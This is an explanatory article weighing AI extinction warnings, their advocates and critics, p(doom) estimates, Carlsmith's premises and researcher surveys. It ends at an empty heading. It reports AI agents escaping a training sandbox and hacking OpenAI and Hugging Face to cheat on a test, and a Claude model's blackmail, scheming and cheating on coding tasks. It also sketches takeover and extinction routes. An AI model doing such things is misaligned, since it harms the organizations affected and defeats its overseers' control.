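# AI doomsday warnings: how to judge them, the people who give them and the responses they call for

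## What the doomsday stance is and who holds it

AI doomsday warnings are public claims that artificial intelligence could kill every human being or permanently end human control over the future. Someone takes a doomsday stance when they treat human extinction from AI as likely enough to change what they believe, what they demand in public or what they do in private. The people who give these warnings, the advocates, include academics, campaigners, and people who work at or run the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The subject reached a wide public in the spring of 2023 and again, with much more force, in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning that the industry was gambling with people's lives.

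### The terms

Extinction here means that no humans remain. Disempowerment means that humans permanently lose control over the future, whether or not many of them die. A population that lived comfortably but could never again overrule its machines would count as disempowered. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend.

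The usual fear is that a company builds a superintelligence, the system turns out to be misaligned, and people can neither outwit it nor switch it off. The system need not be conscious or hate anyone. Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* gives the example of a very capable system with a broad environmental goal, whose makers failed to specify everything else that people value. The danger is that the system becomes extremely good at reaching its goal. Besides loss of control, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists a danger that doesn't require misalignment, which is that people could turn powerful AI into a weapon or use it to make biological weapons.

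A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that AI ends in catastrophe. The shorthand seems to go back to a 2009 comment on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI, and it spread to the newspapers in 2023. It has no fixed definition, and people use it to mean very different things. Scott Alexander, a blogger who is more careful than most about this, gives separate figures in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He defines a point of no return as the point after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them, and he gives a 20% chance that the first AIs past that point will want to. If they don't eliminate humanity, he sees a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails its potential, such as partly misaligned AI, a vicious regime with obedient AI, or a war on the way there. The combined probability is 0.20 + (0.80 × 0.30)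 = 0.44, so Alexander's p(doom) is 20% or 44%, depending on what "doom" means. Both figures assume that companies keep working on safety about as hard as they do now. With only normal corporate incentives, his 20% becomes 50%.

It is also easy to misquote a forecast's deadline. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on preventing misalignment, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quoted him correctly but a few lines later gave the deadline as 2030.

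### Belief, demand and conduct

A full doomsday stance has three parts: a belief about how probable the catastrophe is, a public demand to slow, pause or ban AI development, and a change in how the person lives. That change might be a new career, different savings or prepping, which means preparing privately to survive a disaster. Many people have only one or two of the three parts.

In the summer of 2026 Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, reports that Tsimerman feared AI could kill everyone, but also saw little future for the kind of mathematics he liked doing. The second reason makes his career change somewhat weaker evidence of fear than it looks. Tsimerman then founded an institute for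 mathematical work on AI safety and asked Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, to join its advisory panel. Gowers agreed, though he did not share Tsimerman's level of concern. He didn't know how worried he ought to be, and because the stakes were so high, he wanted as many people as possible to think about it.

Gowers also admits that he actively avoided the subject for a while because he was afraid of where it would lead. He wondered whether, if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he could look his small grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce that chance. He was putting off examining a belief because of what he would have to do if he accepted it. That is a reason to be somewhat cautious about confident dismissals as well as confident warnings.

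People can also believe that AI is very dangerous without calling for a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, thinks that sufficiently advanced AI would present enormous risks. Yet in *We're not ready* he treats whether to pause as a separate question, and he had spent the preceding months helping to get companies to adopt responsible scaling policies, which are commitments to strengthen safety measures as models become more capable. He also discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Alexander's difficulty with a pause is practical. If the United States wanted one today and opened talks with China, he thinks there is a 15% chance that the talks would produce a well-designed pause acceptable to both countries and to most of the people who work on AI safety.

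*Varieties of doom*, whose writer sometimes gave a p(doom) of 12%, objects to the idea that any figure above 10% settles what a person should do about AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told reporters in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", while his company was building some of the most powerful models in existence. People can hold that belief and keep building AI, though it is debatable whether doing so is coherent or honest.

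### How likely they think it is

Rob Bensinger is a writer long associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for many years. In *AI Views Snapshots* (2023), he complained that online discussion had shrunk to which tribe a person belonged to. He later proposed sorting people into four bands by their numbers.

| Band | Bensinger's label | People in it, with their stated figures |
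|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | AGI risk fractionalist | Yann LeCun, AI scientist: under 0.01% (April 2024) |
| 2–20% | AGI-wary | Geoffrey Hinton, pioneer of neural networks: 10–20% (June 2024); Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network: 12% (August 2025) |
| 20–80% | AGI-alarmed | Paul Christiano, alignment researcher: 50% (April 2023); Dario Amodei: 25% (September 2025); Geoffrey Irving, AI safety researcher: 50% (October 2026) |
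| Above 80% | AGI-grim | Connor Leahy, AI researcher: over 90% (November 2024); Max Tegmark, physicist: over 90% (April 2025); Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of MIRI: over 95% (as Shendruk listed it in September 2026) |

"AGI" in the labels stands for artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that can do whatever people can do.

The bands group estimates for different events. Christiano gave a 50% chance that humanity will have irreversibly damaged its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20% chance of mass death. Irving's 50% applies if someone builds superintelligence. Hinton could fit in either of two rows, because his own impression was above 50% but he lowered it to 10–20% after allowing for the opinions of others. The median answer in surveys of AI researchers is between 5% and 10%, so most respondents are far from the bottom row.

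### The word "doomer"

Critics most often call all these people "doomers", a word borrowed from earlier uses. In 2008 reporters were already writing about "doomers" on internet forums whose members expected oil to run short and society to collapse. Ten years later, users of the message board 4chan drew a cartoon character called the Doomer, a man in his twenties who had stopped trying. His name was modeled on the mocking "boomer". Arguments over a 2019 essay by the novelist Jonathan Franzen, who thought climate catastrophe was unavoidable, brought the word to a general audience.

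Fatalism was a large part of that older meaning, but it fits the AI case badly. Yudkowsky, for example, thinks humanity will probably fail to save itself but should try anyway. There is also no agreed p(doom) above which someone counts as a doomer. *Some reasons to not say doomer* reports that its writer had assumed the threshold was about 80%, but got several different answers when asking around at a party. *Varieties of doom* sets it at 10%. Critics also call Hinton a doomer, though his published figure is in the second-lowest band.

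*Some reasons to not say doomer* objects that the label turns a belief into an identity, which is a better objection than vagueness. People defend their identities, which makes them harder to revise than beliefs when the evidence changes. Outsiders also use the term far more often than the people it describes. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, likewise cites "doomer", along with "accelerationist" for the opposite side, as a sign that the online debate had begun to turn tribal. Replacements such as "AI pessimist" have not caught on. Nevin Freeman's search for an alternative ended at "AI prepper", which a commenter in *What's in a name* declined. "Advocate" has the advantage of describing something a person does.

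### From the pause letter to September 2026

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped to start, published an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not do so quickly. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 early signatories, among them Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari also signed, according to the institute's newsletter, and the total eventually passed 31,000. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause did not mean a halt to all AI research or to the use of products already on the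 market.

Someone with a very low p(doom) could have signed the letter in good conscience. It does not contain the word "extinction", and although its signatories asked whether humanity should risk "loss of control of our civilization", they also asked about propaganda and automated jobs in the same paragraph.

Ten weeks later, on 30 May, Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a text of the opposite kind, a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Amodei, and the people who wrote the standard textbook on AI. Meta's leaders did not sign. The organizers kept the statement short on purpose. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that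 they thought people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to open up discussion. The sentence includes no probability or policy, so company heads could sign it and go on training larger models, as several did.

Public attention then moved elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024, saying that the company was not behaving responsibly in pursuing superintelligence, but he got far less attention than Coxon later did. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 after enormous publicity, and many users were disappointed. David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI czar, said, "The Doomer narratives were wrong".

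Concern about AI doom subsided in the press and in Washington, but the advocates were still worried. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* draws on interviews with 20 people, who mostly thought that dangerous systems were slightly further off than they had supposed, and were glad of it. But Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, said the case for concern "isn't about imminence", and Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thought the matter urgent even if AGI were 30 years away. The advocates' public demands had also become tougher. In the autumn of 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for building it. That call has more than four times as many signatures as the pause letter.

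It ended on 8 September 2026 with Coxon's post, which had 164.8 million views within days. Noah Smith, an economics blogger, writes in Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that he isn't sure why this resignation spread when similar ones had not. He guesses it may have been because AI had just solved one of the most important open problems in mathematics, and a swarm of AI agents had hacked several companies to cheat on a test. Part of the shock may also have come from a difference in how people understand probabilities. Inside a lab, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. To everyone else it sounds like a safety engineer announcing a one-in-ten chance that the plane crashes.

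Politicians reacted quickly. Senator Bernie Sanders began drafting a bill to ban superintelligence, with 20-year prison sentences for people who work on it. Barack Obama urged Democrats to focus on AI risk. Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, and Musk, Altman and Hassabis soon agreed.

### The critics

Some critics, including LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker, think the risk is tiny. Pinker argues that advocates treat intelligence as a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals through clever people to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any real intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that he needs no such theory. He says later models are plainly more intelligent than earlier ones and will at some point surpass people.

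Others accept that AI is dangerous but expect the danger later or see it in different harms. Gary Marcus, a veteran AI skeptic, thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon. But he also calls Coxon's account of the thinking inside two leading labs plausible and disconcerting, in a passage that Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* quotes in full. AI ethics researchers also want regulation, but for harms that are already happening, and many of them regard AGI as science fiction or a scam. This split dates back to at least 2023, when *AI Risks*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, described factions fighting over far-off dangers, present harms, business revenue and national security.

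A third group looks at who gains from doomsday warnings. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, sees a billionaire campaign to profit from public panic. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, says the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story. Shendruk also doubts the numbers, calling p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", and adds that while people worry about the end of the world, they may worry less about scams, deepfakes and who gets to write the rules.

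These critics are often answering different questions. Judging a doomsday warning means asking separately whether the claim is true, whether the speaker is sincere, and whether the response is in proportion to the risk. Humanity could be in danger even if Tenbarge and Ball are right about who profits, and Hubinger could be sincere but wrong by a factor of a hundred. Gowers calculates that if mathematicians lowered the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. That is a strong argument for joining an advisory panel, but sending people to prison for 20 years requires a much stronger one.

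## What the warning claims, and whether the argument holds

"AI could kill us all" is too vague to judge. To argue about it, people need to know exactly what would happen, by when, how and under what conditions. Most public warnings leave out at least two of these.

In a resignation post, as quoted by Ball, Coxon said that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". This claim has an outcome and a deadline, but it describes what developers believe, and "could" fits a 1% chance as well as a 50% chance. Hubinger's version is better because it gives a probability, more than 10% within a decade, though it still leaves out the conditions and how the deaths would happen. A critic could say which part is wrong in a fuller version, such as "If companies keep developing AI about as fast and as carefully as they do now, there is more than a 10% chance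 that by September 2036 an AI system they can't control will have killed every human being."

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title's claim is conditional, so someone can think it very likely to be true and still have a much lower p(doom). Suppose someone puts the chance of death at 95% if anyone builds superintelligence, but sees only a 10% chance of anyone building it in the next ten years. Their p(doom) for the decade from this cause is 9.5%, slightly lower than Hubinger's.

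### The steps from superintelligence to extinction

Advocates disagree about details, but most of them would accept something like this:

1. Companies will be able to build AI that outperforms people at the tasks that bring power, such as science, engineering, strategy and persuasion.
2. They will build it and put it to use.
3. Some of these systems will have aims that their makers did not intend.
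4. Those systems will seek power, because power helps with almost any aim.
5. People will not notice in time, or will notice and fail to stop them.
6. The systems will end up in permanent control.
7. Every human will then die, either because the systems want people out of the way or as a side effect of something else they are doing.

The conclusion depends on all seven premises. A person can accept everything up to permanent control and still think extinction fairly unlikely. Christiano's estimates suggest a similar view, since he gives mass death less than half the probability he gives irreversible damage to humanity's future.

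### Carlsmith's numbers

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, circulated the best-known numerical version of the argument in 2021. It came out in 2022 as *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Carlsmith used six premises about the period up to 2070 and estimated how likely each one is if the earlier ones are true. The last column below gives invented estimates, for comparison, from somebody a bit more worried than Carlsmith was.

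| Premise, in brief | Carlsmith, 2021 | More worried |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a bearable cost, AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 80% |
| Companies or governments have strong reasons to build and use it | 80% | 90% |
| Making a version that never seeks power against its makers' wishes is much harder than making a flawed one that people would still want to use | 40% | 60% |
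| Some systems in use do seek power like this, and cause over a trillion dollars of harm | 65% | 80% |
| They go on to disempower nearly everyone for good | 40% | 60% |
| Losing control in this way destroys most of what humanity's future could have been | 95% | 95% |
| **All six together** | **5.1%** | **19.7%** |

None of the higher figures looks extreme. Each is 10 to 20 percentage points above Carlsmith's, but together they make the result almost four times as large. Two people can disagree mildly about five questions, do the arithmetic correctly, and end up at 5% and 20%. In a note added in May 2022, Carlsmith raised his own estimate to above 10%.

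Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes Pinker's complaint that people worried about AI lay out a chain of abstract reasoning, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". But when each assumption is given a probability, a long chain of dubious ones produces a low estimate, as Carlsmith's did. The real problem is that the estimate depends on how someone divides the question into steps. Ten steps at 80% each come to 11%, and almost anything looks improbable when divided into enough steps. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy.

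People also often fail to assume that the earlier steps have happened when they estimate the later ones. Suppose AI is equally likely to be very hard to control, in which case each of five steps has a 95% probability, or easy to control, in which case each has a 20% probability. Someone who averages the two will give every step 57.5%, multiply, and get 6%. The correct answer is 39%, because if the first few steps have happened, AI is almost certainly hard to control, and the later steps are much more likely than the average suggests.

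A chain can err in the other direction by leaving out a step. Carlsmith's gives a 5.4% chance of permanent disempowerment, which could happen without anyone dying, so it needs another step to produce a figure for extinction. Someone who thinks half of such cases would end with everyone dead should put extinction at 2.7%. Carlsmith's total also covers only the danger from systems that seek power. He acknowledged many other reasons to worry about AI, including other routes to existential catastrophe.

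### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Alexander and Pinker argued over these premises in the autumn of 2026, after Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling such debates a spectator sport. He stood by his claim that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", beginning with the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and ends up using human bodies as raw material. Alexander replied at length, and Pinker published a longer response, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), in November.

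Alexander and Pinker agree about more than their tone suggests. In the satirical scorecard *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) points out that both consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it. They disagree about what kind of thing AI is.

Pinker's objection to treating intelligence as a single quantity has some force against the way people in the industry talk. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, warned that humanity could lose control to a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field", as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported. Nobody has a scale on which "1,000 times smarter" means anything. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* makes the same objection to ranking models as preschoolers, elementary schoolers and high schoolers. Those grades measure an amount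 of intelligence only if children develop along a single line, and development may instead be a series of different changes that human children happen to go through in order.

Alexander has evidence that the abilities go together. The AIs that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and forecast political events best, often without specific training in those skills. He cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' scores on any given benchmark, and he points to similar common factors in rats and primates. He also borrows a joke from a 2017 paper, which argued that machines can never be larger than humans because size has many dimensions. Some comparisons of size are unclear, since a snake is longer than a person but not as tall, but a cruise ship is still bigger than a person.

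Alexander has the stronger argument here, but the case for extinction risk doesn't really depend on it. The AI in Carlsmith's first premise has to outperform the best people at particular tasks, including research, military and political strategy, engineering and persuasion. Such a system would be dangerous even if those tasks had nothing in common. The premise has also become easier to believe since 2021. Wang's warning came days after Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. Success in mathematics doesn't show that an AI would be as good at politics, however. Alexander accepts that present systems are better than people at many things and worse at others, and expects them to reach human level in the weaker areas later.

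Pinker's other point, that even a very intelligent system has to observe and experiment to learn about the world, is harder to answer. A system in a data center can't work out how a new virus will spread by reasoning alone. Someone has to grow the virus, which takes time, equipment and materials, and other people may notice. In *Pinker on alignment and intelligence*, Hanania says he came to the subject through a related idea, that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. If that is right, it is a reason to put the probability of going from seeking power to permanently having it below Carlsmith's 40%. It has little bearing on whether companies can build such systems.

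### Whether intelligence brings a drive for power

Pinker also thinks that doomsday scenarios confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate, according to *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a summary of his first letter by the Chinese technology site IT之家. He made the same argument in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Humans have both intelligence and ambition, he argues, because natural selection is a competition and produced both, but engineers need not build ambition into an intelligent machine.

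Advocates accept most of this. They agree that intelligence doesn't determine a system's goals, which is why they don't expect a superintelligence to be kind by default. Their argument for power-seeking is that power is useful. A system with almost any long-term aim will do better with more computers, more money and nobody able to switch it off. If it plans well enough, it may pursue these things without any urge to rule. Singal notes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that advocates have long said an AI could kill people without malice.

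A small real example occurred in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a training environment that should have kept them isolated from one another. By Singal's account, they worked out how to communicate and coordinate, then hacked OpenAI's infrastructure and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They were trying to cheat on a test, and nothing suggests that they wanted to dominate anyone. But they took unauthorized access because it helped with a score, which is how advocates expect power-seeking to begin.

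It is much weaker evidence for the rest of the argument. An agent pursuing a test score has no obvious reason to take over a country once it has the score. Pinker can fairly reply that the dangerous case requires a system with open-ended aims and no competing considerations, and that engineers don't have to build one. Whether they will depends partly on what sells. Companies want agents that can pursue a large goal for weeks with little supervision, and such agents are closer to the dangerous case than a chatbot that answers one question and stops.

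### Yudkowsky and Soares: unpredictable aims and a single try

Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers couldn't avoid building such a system even if they wanted to. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) quote Yudkowsky and Soares's book at length to attack it. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in whether the argument holds.

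The book's central claim is that nobody can predict what an AI will want from how it was trained. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans ended up loving ice cream. Similarly, developers adjust a network until its outputs score well, and it ends up with whatever drives happened to produce those scores. Those drives may lead to quite different behavior once the system has more power. Yudkowsky and Soares call it "vanishingly unlikely" that a mature AI's preferences will match ours, however its makers train it.

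Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution is a bad comparison. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains very little of what is in a brain and nothing that a person learns in life. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network step by step to reduce its errors, changes every connection directly. They think upbringing is a closer match. Someone raised in a culture where everybody believes that lending money at interest is immoral will reliably come to believe it too.

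Barnett and colleagues are right that gradient descent is a much finer tool than natural selection, though the writer Robert Wright holds, in Mounk's *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us*, that training a language model resembles evolution as much as learning. The lending example is also less comforting than they intend, because some medieval Christians who grew up with exactly that rule invented elaborate contracts to get around it. Training gives developers a good deal of what they aim for, which makes "vanishingly unlikely" look overconfident. But it doesn't give them everything, and the argument for danger requires only that a very powerful system differ seriously from what they aimed for.

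The book's second main claim is that there will be only one try. Engineers can test their methods only on AI that is too weak to kill everyone, and those methods then have to work on AI that is strong enough to. Airplane designers can learn from a crash, but Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody would be left to learn from a failure with superintelligence.

Barnett and colleagues doubt that such a sharp line exists. Their example is Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. They expect AI systems to spend a long time in this middle ground, strong enough to resist control in some circumstances but not in others, while people watch for problems and correct them. They add that this is already happening. OpenAI's models became far better at doing what users told them between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and patched it.

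Slow progress weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's argument more than Carlsmith's, because Carlsmith deliberately put less weight on sudden leaps in capability and on one system dominating the world. But slow progress helps only if people notice the failures, survive them and respond. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates Carlsmith's premises, includes the claim that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Such a system could behave well during tests and then stop. And in July 2026, OpenAI learned that its own agents had escaped only when Hugging Face told it.

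Pinker's view of safety is closest to that of Barnett and colleagues. In IT之家's summary, he takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, and thinks the remedy is careful safety engineering with independent oversight, liability and human control. But he also admits that he did not expect AI companies to release products so recklessly. This is awkward for his argument, because his remedy depends on companies and governments carrying it out. Ordinary engineering made flying safe in a world where regulators could ground planes and airlines paid for crashes. Alexander's estimates also depend on how companies behave, since he is far more pessimistic about those that follow only normal corporate incentives.

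### From takeover to the death of everyone

In a September 2026 post called "No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030", Gary Marcus objected that nobody has shown how an AI taking control would lead to the death of every person on Earth. Talking Points Memo reports his related complaint that most of the insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields it would supposedly come from. As an example of something easier to picture, it describes a rogue AI that seizes the Pacific Northwest's electrical grid and locks everyone else out. That would be a catastrophe, but engineers would probably get the grid back.

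*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of the policy institute RAND, examines whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate. It argues that even if AI set off every warhead in the world, some people would probably survive the blasts, the fallout and the cold that followed, because humans are so numerous and widely scattered.

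They could not rule out the other two. Disease is the more familiar danger, but killing everyone with it is hard. An infection that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive, many of them in remote places, and the AI would then have to find them. (In the passage Pinker quotes from the AI 2027 scenario, which Alexander co-wrote, drones do this.) Heating the planet would take industrial production of gases that trap thousands of times as much heat as carbon dioxide.

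The RAND researchers concluded that in all these cases an AI would need to have extinction as a goal, control the relevant physical systems, get help from people or hide its actions from them, and keep itself running after they were gone. By Robbins' account, Pinker sees AI's dependence on human-made chips and electricity as insurance against an apocalypse, while Alexander expects people to hand the power over. An AI that killed everyone while it still needed technicians would destroy itself too, but it would no longer need them once robots could run the mines, chip factories and power stations.

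Advocates of the warning answer demands for a detailed route to catastrophe with a chess analogy. A person who plays against the best computer program can't say which moves will beat them, but can be quite sure of losing. That is a good reason to expect a superintelligence to win a struggle for control if a way to win exists. It's a worse reason to expect everyone to die. A winner doesn't always have a reason to kill the losers, and, unlike the possibility of checkmate in chess, an easy way to kill the last 800,000 people isn't guaranteed to exist.

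Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction as a side effect, even if the AI doesn't aim to kill anyone. The RAND study's list of requirements leaves out this possibility. A machine economy that kept growing without keeping the planet habitable could make it too hot for people to survive. The RAND researchers took some comfort in expecting extinction to be slow enough for people to notice and respond. But people could respond only while they still had enough control, so slowness wouldn't help after a permanent takeover.

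Killing every human is therefore hard, and nobody has shown in detail that an AI would do it. But it is possible, and it would be much easier for an AI that was already in control and no longer needed human workers. A person's estimate for extinction should be clearly lower than their estimate for disempowerment, and giving one number for both obscures the difference.

### The charge that nobody could prove it wrong

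Barnett and colleagues' harshest criticism is that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory fits any observation. Yudkowsky and Soares treat a chatbot's bad behavior as a sign of alien drives, but say its good behavior shows very little about what it wants, because it learned to act friendly in training. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings in homemade cookies. The coworker could be planning to poison everyone, but nobody takes that idea seriously without specific evidence.

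They want a theory that makes predictions about weaker systems, and don't need to see a murderous superintelligence first. They say Yudkowsky and Soares never foresaw language models or how easily developers would get them to behave in a friendly way. They consider the book closer to theology than to science. Its chapter on why to expect misalignment has about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens, more than 1,400 words on an imaginary company, and almost no empirical research.

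The book's online appendix does give real cases. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 schemed and resorted to blackmail, an earlier Claude model regularly cheated on coding tasks, and xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this is human behavior, noting that Hitler was a real person, and that it supports a theory of human drives better than one of alien drives. One commenter on their essay replied that a human being with superhuman powers could also be a disaster. That seems right, because the risk of extinction depends on whether a powerful system's aims conflict with other people's survival, as human aims often have.

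The cookie comparison is better, but it leaves out the training. A chatbot has been corrected thousands of times until it looked well-behaved, and a coworker hasn't, so good behavior is weaker evidence from a chatbot than from a coworker. But it must count for something if bad behavior does. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI has dangerous drives, and expects to see blackmail in tests 60% of the time if it does and 20% of the time if it doesn't. Seeing blackmail should raise their estimate to 75%, and not seeing it should lower their estimate to 33%. Anyone who counts Claude's blackmail in favor of the theory must also count years of well-behaved models at least slightly against it.

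Another commenter defended arguments from logic. Some dangerous behavior, such as a model strategically deceiving its trainers, may not appear until systems can do it well. When researchers produce an early version on purpose, critics call the experiment artificial. That complaint is fair, but critics who make it should also say what kind of demonstration would change their minds.

The book's thesis is falsifiable in principle. If someone built a superintelligence with today's methods and everyone was still alive many years later, Yudkowsky and Soares would be wrong. No one should want to start with that test, so the useful evidence has to come from weaker systems and from how the world around them changes.

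| Question | Would make extinction more likely | Would make it less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Do developers get the aims they train for? | Corrections that worked on one model fail on more capable ones | Unintended behavior keeps falling as models improve, including when they can't tell that anyone is testing them |
| Do systems seek power? | Agents gather money, computers or copies of themselves beyond what a task needs, without testers nudging them | Agents on long tasks leave such opportunities alone and accept being switched off |
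| Will there be more than one try? | Outsiders keep finding serious failures before the company does | Companies catch failures early, and the same ones don't come back |
| Could AI do without people? | Robots run mines, chip factories and power stations with hardly any staff | Those industries go on needing large numbers of skilled workers |

The OpenAI breakout is evidence for the left-hand column on power and on the number of tries, but it helps less in deciding between Yudkowsky and Soares and their critics. In November 2025 Barnett and colleagues named reward hacking, in which a system games its score instead of doing the task, as one of the most plausible future risks from AI. Eight months later a swarm of agents hacked another company to cheat on a test. Yudkowsky and Soares can call that an alien drive, and Barnett and colleagues can say they expected something like it. A forecast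 from either side of how serious such incidents would be by the summer of 2026 would have been a better test than the incident alone.

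## How much the probability estimates are worth

An insurer can work out the chance of a house fire from records of many past fires. No such record exists for superintelligence, so every p(doom) comes from judgment. Some people think it over and name a figure. Carlsmith split the question into steps and multiplied their probabilities, but still had to guess each one. Some economists try to infer investors' expectations from bond prices. Most of the group figures that journalists quote come from surveys of AI researchers and from a forecasting tournament.

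A single forecast of 10% is almost impossible to check. If humanity survives to 2036, that won't refute Hubinger, because a 10% risk leaves a 90% chance of survival. Someone who put the risk at 0.1% would have expected survival only slightly more strongly. A forecaster can be checked over many predictions, though. If someone gives a 10% chance to each of a hundred different events and about ten of them happen, their 10% estimates are well calibrated. Nobody can build such a record on human extinction, so the best available test is how well the same people forecast other things.

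### What AI researchers answer

Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences, each time writing to every author whose address it could find. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarizes the latest survey, which dates from December 2024 but was released only in September 2026. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analyzed 1,580 of them, after removing people it had invited by mistake.

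The main question is how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One random group of respondents gets a version with a 100-year deadline, and another gets a version in which the cause is people's inability to control AI systems. In the 2016 survey, the question was only about "extremely bad" outcomes, with extinction as an example. The results of that survey are in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), by Grace and four colleagues. The 2022 and 2023 figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

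| Year of survey | Researchers | Response rate | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% ("extremely bad" outcomes) |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% (main question) |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% (main question) |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% (main question) |

The 2024 answers vary widely. The mean for the main question was 18.3%, well above the median, because some people gave very high figures. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter gave 1% or less, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

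Researchers' fear probably rose only a little between 2023 and 2024, even though their median estimate doubled from 5% to 10%. People like round numbers, so the median tends to jump between those two values. In 2023, 47% of the people who got the main question already gave at least 10%, so a few more were enough to move the median. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

The answers are also not very consistent. In 2023, 51% of the people asked about catastrophe from losing control of AI gave it a probability of at least 10%, compared with 47% of those asked about catastrophe from AI advances of any kind. The narrower event can't be more probable than the broader one. The gap is small and different people answered the two versions, but in 2022 the median was also higher for the narrower event.

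The answers about timing are much more inconsistent. In the 2024 survey, researchers who were asked about tasks saw an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Those who were asked about occupations instead gave 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but every survey has found a similar gap. Grace and colleagues don't know why, and they accept that even the average answer is not an accurate guide when small changes in wording affect the answers this much.

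### Who takes part, and what the questions assume

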